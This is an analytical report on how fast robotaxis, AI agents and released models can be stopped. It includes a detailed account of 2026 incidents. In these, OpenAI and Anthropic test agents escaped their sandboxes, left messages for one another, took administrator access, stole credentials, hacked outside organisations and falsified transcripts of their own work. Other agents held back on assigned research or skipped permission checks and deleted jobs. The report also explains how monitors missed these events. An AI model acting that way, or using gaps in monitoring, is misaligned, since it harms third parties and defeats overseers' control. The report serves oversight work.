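The Senate report emphasises transmission delay. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and the averages other companies gave ranged from about 100 to 300. At 35 mph, a car travels about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds, but 78 metres if the full reply takes five seconds. Most of the delay therefore comes from waiting for a person to take the request and decide, so moving the Philippine centres to the United States would shorten it very little.

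Remote driving is more sensitive to transmission delay, and companies restrict it heavily. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company told the senator that nobody had ever used the tool outside training.

A remote assistant's quick answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the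 bus, and nobody was hurt.

The software acted correctly until a person intervened. Waymo says in its letter that the software can reject bad advice, but in this case the software accepted it. The assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain the mistake. One wrong answer doesn't show how often assistants err. Waymo could estimate that rate by mixing test cases into assistants' work, such as recordings of real scenes for which it already knows the correct answer. It already uses such recordings in training.

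### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights at major intersections, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. The power failure affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that during a one-day power outage, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. A backlog built up, and some replies came late enough to add to the congestion.

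The queue formula in the previous section assumes that requests arrive independently, which is roughly true when one car meets a double-parked lorry and another a fallen branch. But a power cut puts out traffic lights, so many cars request help at once. If 70 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 140 a minute. If 500 cars then request help at the same moment, the last waits over three and a half minutes, and it may need help again at the next unlit traffic light. Meanwhile, the stopped cars block the road for others. Waymo has not published how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted, so the real waits could have been shorter or longer.

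Waymo explained in its letter to the senator that its cars request advice as an extra precaution even when they could confidently proceed. This takes a few seconds on an ordinary day. During the power cut, these requests may have competed for assistants with requests from cars that could not move without help.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. Hiring enough assistants for the worst day of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the year, so it would be cheaper to reduce the number of requests. Zoox, a competitor, told the senator that it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. A company could also program its cars to skip optional confirmation requests once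 a queue forms, but it would first have to show that the cars cross dark intersections safely without confirmation.

Answering cars one at a time may not be enough either. According to a Stanford CIS analysis, some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. California's new rules address part of the problem by requiring companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*. This requirement doesn't ensure that the person who answers can move the car.

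### Taking cars off the road

A regulator acts much more slowly than a driver or an assistant, but can stop a fault from recurring across a whole fleet. California's DMV has done so in two prominent cases.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged them about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The DMV said it did not receive the full video, which showed the dragging, until 13 October, halfway through that period. Cruise maintained that it had shared the video earlier.

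In the second case, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways six days later, on 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV announced the bar on 17 November and also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they held back traffic. By then, Waymo had paused freeway driving in its other markets too.

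| Action | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV suspends Cruise | Crash, 2 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | 22 |
| Waymo pauses freeway driving itself | Passenger's post, 19 May 2026 | By 22 May 2026 | 3 at most |
| DMV bars Waymo from freeways | Route 101 incident, 5 November 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 6 |

The six-day figure understates the delay, because the problem was not new. In May, a passenger had posted that a Waymo "blasted through cones" in a freeway construction zone, and SFist (2026) reported within days that the company had suspended freeway service. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in closed construction zones before that pause, so the three days in the table are a better measure of the response to publicity than of the response to the first fault. Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars and began returning to freeways on 29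 July, starting in Phoenix, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports. The DMV's bar came 176 days after the passenger's post, although Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than nine weeks of that time.

The DMV may have acted faster against Waymo partly because it could impose a narrower restriction. Its 2026 rules authorise restrictions on location, speed, weather or fleet size, so it could close freeways to Waymo and leave city service running. Suspending Cruise stopped all of the company's driverless service in the state. A regulator can justify a narrow restriction on weaker evidence because a mistake does less harm. But two cases are too few to establish this explanation, and the DMV also had more warning about Waymo.

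Even a narrow restriction can cause deaths if it moves passengers into more dangerous cars. Waymo told the senator that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. If the same were true on freeways, the restriction could cause more injuries than it prevented. But Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of those miles were probably on city streets, where a car that enters roadworks is moving more slowly.

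## How quickly have AI laboratories noticed and stopped their own agents?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and neither company had noticed while it was happening. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). AI laboratories ought to be able to intervene much sooner than a road regulator, which has to wait for reports of what a car did, because they can read almost everything their own agents do, including the reasoning agents write out before acting.

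### Reviewing agents after they finish

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff used. An AI model read 99.9% of the traffic, including the agents' reasoning and commands, and passed the more serious cases to people. Review came within 30 minutes after a session ended. The monitor had caught agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet, but OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage.

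With coverage that wide, someone will probably discover a harmful action, but a review that starts after the session can't prevent it. If an agent deletes a database ten minutes into a two-hour task, a reviewer who sees the case half an hour after the task ends is 2 hours and 20 minutes late. The delay grows with the length of the task. Each test run in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so even a reviewer who met the 30-minute deadline could have been more than a day late. After a late review, staff can still revoke stolen credentials, warn the victims and fix the fault before the next run.

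The 99.9% figure also covered only coding work by staff. The year's best-known incident began in research, which includes training and testing new models. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that its monitoring had focused more on internal coding than on research.

### From the first alert to the last shutdown

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in a closed environment without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no model had solved 198 of the 898. Agents looked elsewhere for solutions and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred it might have the answers.

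| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission and left one another messages on an internal server | An internal team noticed |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Responders traced a security alert to the test; on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
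| 7 July | | Resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced an attack; OpenAI asked whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Used internal accounts in unusual ways | Received an alert and began to investigate |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Began stopping the test runs |
| 29 July | | Shut down the last related model |

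OpenAI revoked the credentials eight days after the first security alert and about 40 days after the internal team's observation in late May. Stopping the test immediately on 27 June would not have kept the agents out of the server, because they had gained administrator access the evening before. But by 29 June they could also run their own programs on it, and they shared credentials and results for another week. This activity ended only after the server failed, which made people look again.

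The delay also affected what the models learned. During the weeks when agents could use the server to exchange messages and reach the internet, OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the intrusion. After OpenAI rebuilt the server, agents running that model soon found a new way to leave messages there.

OpenAI closed the routes to the internet that it knew about before resuming the tests on 7 July. Agents got out by another route at 00:06 on 8 July, and no alert led OpenAI to them for eleven and a half days. In that time they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from their first command on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, so a response that took days could not have interrupted them before they gained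 that access.

The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack, this time on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later. Meanwhile, the agents made a good deal of progress:

| Time on 19 July | Time since the alert | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool |
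| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Full control of a machine outside their closed environment |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | A new administrator account |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | The solution to a test task |

If responders had stopped the runs within two and a half hours, the agents would not have read the secrets. Responders deleted the administrator account at 00:55 the next morning, about eight hours after an agent created it.

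Some of the agents involved on 19 July ran a different model, one not used in the earlier intrusion. They regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left on the server, so the failure to notice the first attack made the next one easier.

OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). By then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, according to OpenAI's public statement (2026).

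Shutting down the models took even longer. On 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the family of research models. Someone then found another version that was still receiving a little traffic, and OpenAI shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. The danger may have been small because traffic was low, but staff can stop only the models they know are running.

### Detection, judgement and execution

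The response failed in three ways, which call for different remedies.

OpenAI failed to detect the Hugging Face intrusion between 8 and 19 July. The alert that eventually led OpenAI to it was about something else and came six days after the intrusion ended.

The monitoring worked on 27 June. Responders established that agents were using a server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but on-call staff let the test continue. One possible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so almost any alert is easy to explain away. An internal team had seen similar messages in May, but that information did not reach the leaders in charge of incident response. They did not appreciate the significance of the agents' messages on 5 and 6 July, so they resumed testing without understanding how the agents were working together. OpenAI concedes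 that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Execution also failed: closing the known routes on 5 and 6 July left another one open, and the shutdown later in the month missed a model. The delay of 5 hours and 34 minutes on 19 July is harder to classify. OpenAI says it stopped the tests shortly after investigating the alert, so responders probably spent most of that time working out what the alert meant. But OpenAI is building a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of model or task, which suggests that responders had no quick way to do so.

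Knight Capital's staff had likewise searched for the cause of a fault while the faulty system kept running. OpenAI had less reason to wait than a trading firm, because pausing a test doesn't disrupt customers and staff can run it again the next day.

### The 30-minute rules

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. Under deadlines OpenAI has set, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

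On 19 July, these deadlines would have required a pause by 13:03, 1 hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. They would also have changed the decision on 27 June. Staff could not have dismissed that alert as a false alarm, because they had confirmed that the agents were doing something they shouldn't. The new rules require someone to make the case for continuing, whereas previously someone had to make the case for stopping.

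The deadlines start only when a monitor flags the activity, so they don't limit how long it can go undetected. They also don't help if staff are too quick to declare a false alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Automatic termination would help only when nobody responds, not when someone responds quickly but wrongly.

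OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers was at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have gone out before 04:38 on 10 July. Even if staff had taken the full half-hour to investigate, they would have had about a day left before the breach.

That would have been ample time to stop the runs, but people who are paged must still decide to stop them, and on 27 June they had let the test continue. OpenAI also made the assessment after studying how these agents behaved, and a monitor improved after one incident will probably do better on that incident than on the next. Outside investigators did not check the claim, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. False records can also mislead a monitor. *Brief independent investigation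 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some agents falsified entries in the transcripts of their own work, although the investigators did not see any of them alter the source logs.

### How long problems went unnoticed at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. As *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake at an outside testing company had left the connection open.

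Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, identified the three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. But the earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. Stopping the tests could prevent further intrusions, but the ones Anthropic found had ended long before. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

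Outsiders did interrupt one of the attacks. Claude had published a malicious software package in a public repository that programmers use, and the repository's automated security removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

The first review also missed an incident. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a set of runs that it had not searched. One of them contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then filtered 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that remained. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

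In the January incident, the agent broke into other organisations' systems after it had tried to abort its task and couldn't. In one of the later incidents, an agent stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in that transcript, it usually carried on with the attack, so the agent's decision to stop may have been luck. Agents need a way to end their tasks, but people can't rely on them to use it.

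#### Why the monitoring missed them

Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally had software check only a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's account of the company's report, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in a type of traffic of which its monitor checked only 0.2%. Sampling whole runs at random would give a 1 in 500 chance of checking any particular run. Sampling individual requests would give a 63% chance of checking at least one from a run of 500, but that request might look harmless without the rest. After software filters out false alarms, researchers examine about 50 cases a week by hand.

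Anthropic has since added a real-time monitor. When an agent tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. That person decides what happens next but no longer has to stop the agent in time.

In tests on the three original incidents, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Other new monitors, which read an agent's reasoning afterwards, missed the incident with the malicious package because the agent's reasoning led them to classify its environment as simulated. OpenAI's new system could have the same weakness, since it examines agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

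#### Problems that no alert revealed

Anthropic's risk report, published on 14 August, describes several other failures. In one experiment, Claude agents were to create training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. One agent had misgivings, decided to stop looking for new methods, and wrote this in the agents' shared notebook. Others followed its example. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, the automated scores still looked normal, and nobody noticed for three days, until a member of staff wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook.

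A much longer failure affected people's conversations with the models. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic collected feedback from contractors without the filter that should have blocked dangerous biological requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of exchanges at 133 million. The setting that disabled the filter also disabled the record of what it would have flagged, so the lack of warnings looked like a lack of dangerous requests. Anthropic later had a model search the stored conversations. The model flagged 62 outside authorised tests, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. A daily test with a known dangerous request could have revealed the fault within a day.

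In another case, contractors obtained a key that gave them access to an unreleased model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Those 90 minutes were less than half a percent of that time, so only faster detection could have shortened the access much.

| Problem | Time before the laboratory knew | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face | 9 days | An alert about other activity, then contact with Hugging Face |
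| Claude's intrusions in April | At least 12 weeks | A review prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
| Claude's intrusion in January | At least 6 months | Gathering records for outside investigators |
| Claude agents holding back on research | 3 days | Slow progress |

None of these problems was discovered through an alert about the problem itself. The cases are not a fair sample, because companies are more likely to publish accounts of failures than of problems their monitoring caught at once. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic noticed a model learning to cheat during training and went back to a version from three days earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed internal agents at four companies. It concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small groups of agents running without human knowledge, but could not have made them highly resistant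 to security measures.

### What carries over to products

The agents were taking hacking tests and lacked many of the safeguards that customers' agents have, which made intrusions unusually likely. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in products could make agents less than a hundredth as likely to compromise systems outside their task. Auto-review, OpenAI's automated reviewer for coding agents, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that the company tested. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the original incidents, and that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Both companies tested their safeguards on incidents they already knew about, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the safeguards work. Even so, the number of intrusions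 in the hacking tests is a poor guide to how often products will cause them.

The delays are more relevant, because they came largely from people and procedures. A company that runs agents on its own network also needs someone to receive the alert, the authority to stop an agent before the cause is known, and a complete list of what is running. It may well have fewer security specialists than OpenAI.

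One of Anthropic's incidents closely resembled ordinary use. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents in the mode that skips permission checks, which many Claude Code users also choose. One of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Neither the company's logs nor its monitoring covered them, so the damage was the first sign of trouble. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

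Providers can detect some attacks that a single customer would struggle to see. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has found attackers using stolen accounts or keys to target customers' own systems, and caught several only by comparing many requests over time. It therefore wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Customers with agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data would have to give up that privacy for better detection.

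## How are access and released models revoked, and how long does it take?

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel its credentials. Any other program with a copy can keep using them, as OpenAI's agents did when they shared credentials before the Hugging Face intrusion. To prevent this, somebody also has to revoke the agent's access. Revocation can take effect within a second, but many leaked keys stay valid for years because nobody revokes them. Withdrawing a faulty model from the public took one company 16 hours and another about five days.

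### What an agent's credentials are

The simplest credential is an API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove it has permission. It usually works until someone cancels it. Many services use OAuth instead, an internet standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. Suppose the invented benefits office sets up an agent to write to claimants:

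1. An officer signs in and allows the agent to read case files and send letters.
2. The issuer, a server that hands out credentials, gives the agent an access token that works for an hour and a refresh token that lasts much longer.
3. The agent presents the access token whenever it uses the file system or the mail system.
4. When the access token expires, the agent uses the refresh token to get a new one.
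5. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, it passes on some of its permissions.

To cut off the agent, the office has to deal with both its access token and its refresh token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the internet standard for this, requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If the office cancels only the access token, the agent may be able to use the refresh token to get another, while cancelling only the refresh token may leave the current access token working until it expires.

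### Why a revoked token can still work

How soon access ends depends on how the mail system checks tokens:

| | Checked with the issuer | Self-contained |
|---|---|---|
| What the mail system does | Asks the issuer about the token at every use | Reads the permissions and expiry time in the token itself |
| After revocation | Refuses the next request | Accepts requests until the token expires |
| Main drawback | A message to the issuer for every action | A delay before revocation takes effect |

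Suppose the officer revokes a self-contained 60-minute token after 5 minutes. The token still works for another 55 minutes, and at one action a second the agent can take

55 × 60 = 3,300

more actions, even though the officer may think it has stopped.

Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay but create more work for the issuer. The table assumes an office with 1,000 agents that each take one action a second.

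| Design | Longest access after revocation | Further actions per agent | Messages to the issuer per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens | 60 minutes | 3,600 | 1,000 |
| 5-minute tokens | 5 minutes | 300 | 12,000 |
| Check at every use | Almost none | 0 or 1 | 3.6 million |

Checking every use also means that all 1,000 agents stop if the issuer breaks down. Revocation may still not be instant. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that notice of it may reach some of the issuer's servers later than others.

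The issuer's reply is weak evidence that revocation worked. Under the standard, the issuer sends the same success code whether it has cancelled a token or received one that was never valid, so a request with a mistyped token would appear to succeed. Trying the revoked token on the mail system is a better check and a useful part of any drill.

A service that uses self-contained tokens can also receive notices of revocations. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages that one system can send another to reduce or end a user's access, including that of "robotic" users. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for logging in, has approved the profile as a final specification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*. The profile works only between systems that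 have agreed to exchange these messages. A draft by Parecki (2026), *Global Token Revocation*, would let a security tool send an issuer a request to revoke all of a user's tokens at once, which would help when nobody knows which token an attacker has.

### Permissions passed from agent to agent

In the benefits office, authority might pass from the officer to a coordinating agent, then to an agent that drafts letters, and then to the mail system. Each should get only the permissions it needs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth's extensions can record such a chain but don't narrow the permissions at each step. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service in a chain trace an agent's permissions back to the person who gave them.

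If developers use OAuth without adapting it, an agent may reuse the officer's token. The office then can't cut off the agent without also cutting off the officer. One remedy is to keep the real credential in a separate program and give the agent only a reference to it. The office can then cancel the reference, and a thief who copies the reference from the agent can't use it.

Some tokens let an agent pass on part of its permissions without contacting the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved", because there is no clear, immediate way to tell everyone further down the chain. It suggests limiting how many operations an agent may carry out. With a limit of 200, the agent in the earlier example could take at most 200 more actions after revocation, instead of 3,300. But an honest agent with a long task would have to keep requesting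 more operations.

Revocation can also remove too much access. If two departments share the drafting agent, one should be able to withdraw its permission without stopping the other from using the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a method that preserves a shared agent's access as long as at least one independent chain of permission is valid.

Tasks already under way may continue even after every token stops working. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that makes a reservation with an outside service and leaves a message in a queue. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process end. But the queue has already accepted the message, so another program can still turn the reservation into a real transaction.

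Zhu and Wang tested whether an action that an agent had scheduled before a shutdown would still go ahead. It did in two runs where the operator only cancelled the task, and in one where the operator only withdrew the underlying authority. It failed when the service that would carry it out had also been told to refuse it. The tests involved no real outside services, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is. The proposed system reports "indeterminate" when it lacks proof that everything has stopped, which gives the operator a reason to keep checking.

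Official guidance is at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In it, NIST asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and proposed a practical guide based on existing standards. The project would first cover agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk scheduled for November on next steps.

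### Leaked keys that nobody cancels

Fixed keys can last much longer than these delays. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched the public code of about 10 million websites for keys that should have been secret. They found 1,748 keys that still worked, including 181 for OpenAI. The keys were for 14 services in total.

The keys had been public for 12 months on average, and some for five years. The average probably overstates how long a typical leaked key keeps working, because the researchers counted only keys that still worked in September 2025 and so missed those that owners had revoked within days.

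The researchers then emailed the owners and kept checking:

| | Before the warning | 14 days later | 172 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys still visible on websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys still valid | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

The starting totals differ, probably because some services blocked the validity checks. Within two weeks, owners had removed half of the visible keys from their websites but revoked only 26% of the valid ones. Removing a key from a page does not disable it, so anyone who has copied it or finds an archived version of the page can still use it. Nearly six months after the warning, 56% of the keys still worked. The number of visible keys had risen again, perhaps because developers had accidentally republished them.

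Some owners may have thought that deleting the key solved the problem, and others may never have read the email. A few keys may have been harmless. Revoking a key can also cause outages, because several programs may use the same key and all stop working without it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the risk of such outages as the reason companies don't replace leaked keys.

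GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked keys, retested keys it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked a year later. The keys came from public code, where anyone could have copied them. GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files that connect AI models to outside tools, so credentials that agents use leak too.

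Some cloud providers disable leaked keys without waiting for the owner to act. This may help explain why 55% of the Amazon Web Services keys in the study by Demir and colleagues stopped working within two weeks, compared with one key each for Telegram and the link-shortening service Bitly. Automatic revocation can break a customer's service without warning, but waiting a day for the owner to respond also gives a thief another day to use the key. Keys that expire by default avoid much of this problem because the software that uses them must already be able to replace them.

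### Withdrawing GPT-4o and Grok

A company that hosts a model can replace it or switch it off for everyone, because every request goes through its servers. OpenAI and xAI did so in 2025 after releasing updates that made their chatbots behave badly.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update anyway because its other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

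OpenAI released the update in stages, but the first stage could not reveal the fault because the company was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks contributed to the problem. The same kind of feedback from a larger group of users would probably have misled the company too.

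xAI's update affected Grok's account on the social network X, which replies to users who mention it. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update on 7 July that had accidentally restored old instructions. Some of these told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it repeated extremist views from other users.

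The two timelines, with Grok's in Pacific time, were:

| | GPT-4o | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 24–25 April 2025 | 7 July 2025, about 11 p.m. |
| Earliest known warning | Testers' doubts before release | Press reports by 6 July |
| Company recognised the problem | Sunday 27 April | Morning of 8 July |
| Decision to withdraw | By Monday 28 April | 8 July, by about 3:13 p.m. |
| Withdrawal complete | 29 April | 8 July, about 3:13 p.m. |
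| From release to withdrawal | About 5 days | About 16 hours |

The faulty Grok update went live at 11 p.m. on 7 July. The shutdown came at 3:13 p.m. the next day, according to *groks instructies*, an unofficial copy of xAI's statement. The gap of 16 hours and 13 minutes agrees with the 16 hours xAI gave. But the update can't explain everything, because OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) lists press reports from 6 July, the day before it. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) says the behaviour appeared to stem from a change made over the weekend, which told Grok not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that instruction on 8 July, about two days after the first of these press reports.

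xAI had also had trouble in May, when it blamed an "unauthorized modification" for Grok's Holocaust denial and promised that nobody would be able to change its instructions without review. American lawmakers asked in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) what checks xAI had introduced, and whether tests before the July release had shown any signs of antisemitism.

Both companies had a faster option than a full rollback. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which it says reduced much of the harm. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back overnight and paying users were due to get it later on 29 April.

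xAI switched off Grok's replies on X and left its other services running. That is much simpler than replacing a model while people are using it, so the timelines don't show that xAI was better prepared. Still, at least 3 hours and 13 minutes passed between xAI noticing the problem that morning and disabling the replies. If its staff spent that time looking for the faulty instructions, they made the same choice as Knight Capital's staff. Switching off the account earlier would have cost xAI little except embarrassment.

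Some problems are also harder to recognise than others. One reply praising Hitler shows that something is wrong, but a single flattering answer could be normal. Someone may need to compare many conversations to notice that a model has become more sycophantic, and meanwhile it reaches more people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, which means an average of at least 71 million a day, although some may have used models other than GPT‑4o.

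Neither withdrawal undid what had already happened. On the night of 8 July, the company was still working to remove Grok's posts, according to a statement on Grok's account. OpenAI could not take back advice that people had already followed.

### Cutting off users

AI companies also revoke access for individual users. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). About 42,000 bans were overturned on appeal, according to *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article about Anthropic's report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Figures for earlier periods come from the company's reports of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

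| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the latest period. Spending six minutes on each would take 1,050 reviewers working six hours a day, so software probably makes most of these decisions and people mainly review appeals. At the same pace, the appeals would need about 37 reviewers.

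The low success rate of appeals doesn't show that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand accounts by mistake than let one offender go, as the outlet concludes. The rate would also be low if nearly all the bans were justified, or if reviewers rejected good appeals.

As with the appeals against UnitedHealth's denials, the figures are consistent with a very wide range of error rates. If Anthropic was right to overturn the 42,000 bans, at least 0.4% of all bans were mistakes. If the 11% success rate of appeals applied to every ban, about 1.2 million were mistakes. That is probably too high, because a customer who has lost months of work has more reason to appeal than a spammer with hundreds of accounts. An independent check of 500 randomly chosen bans would be better evidence of accuracy than all 398,000 appeals.

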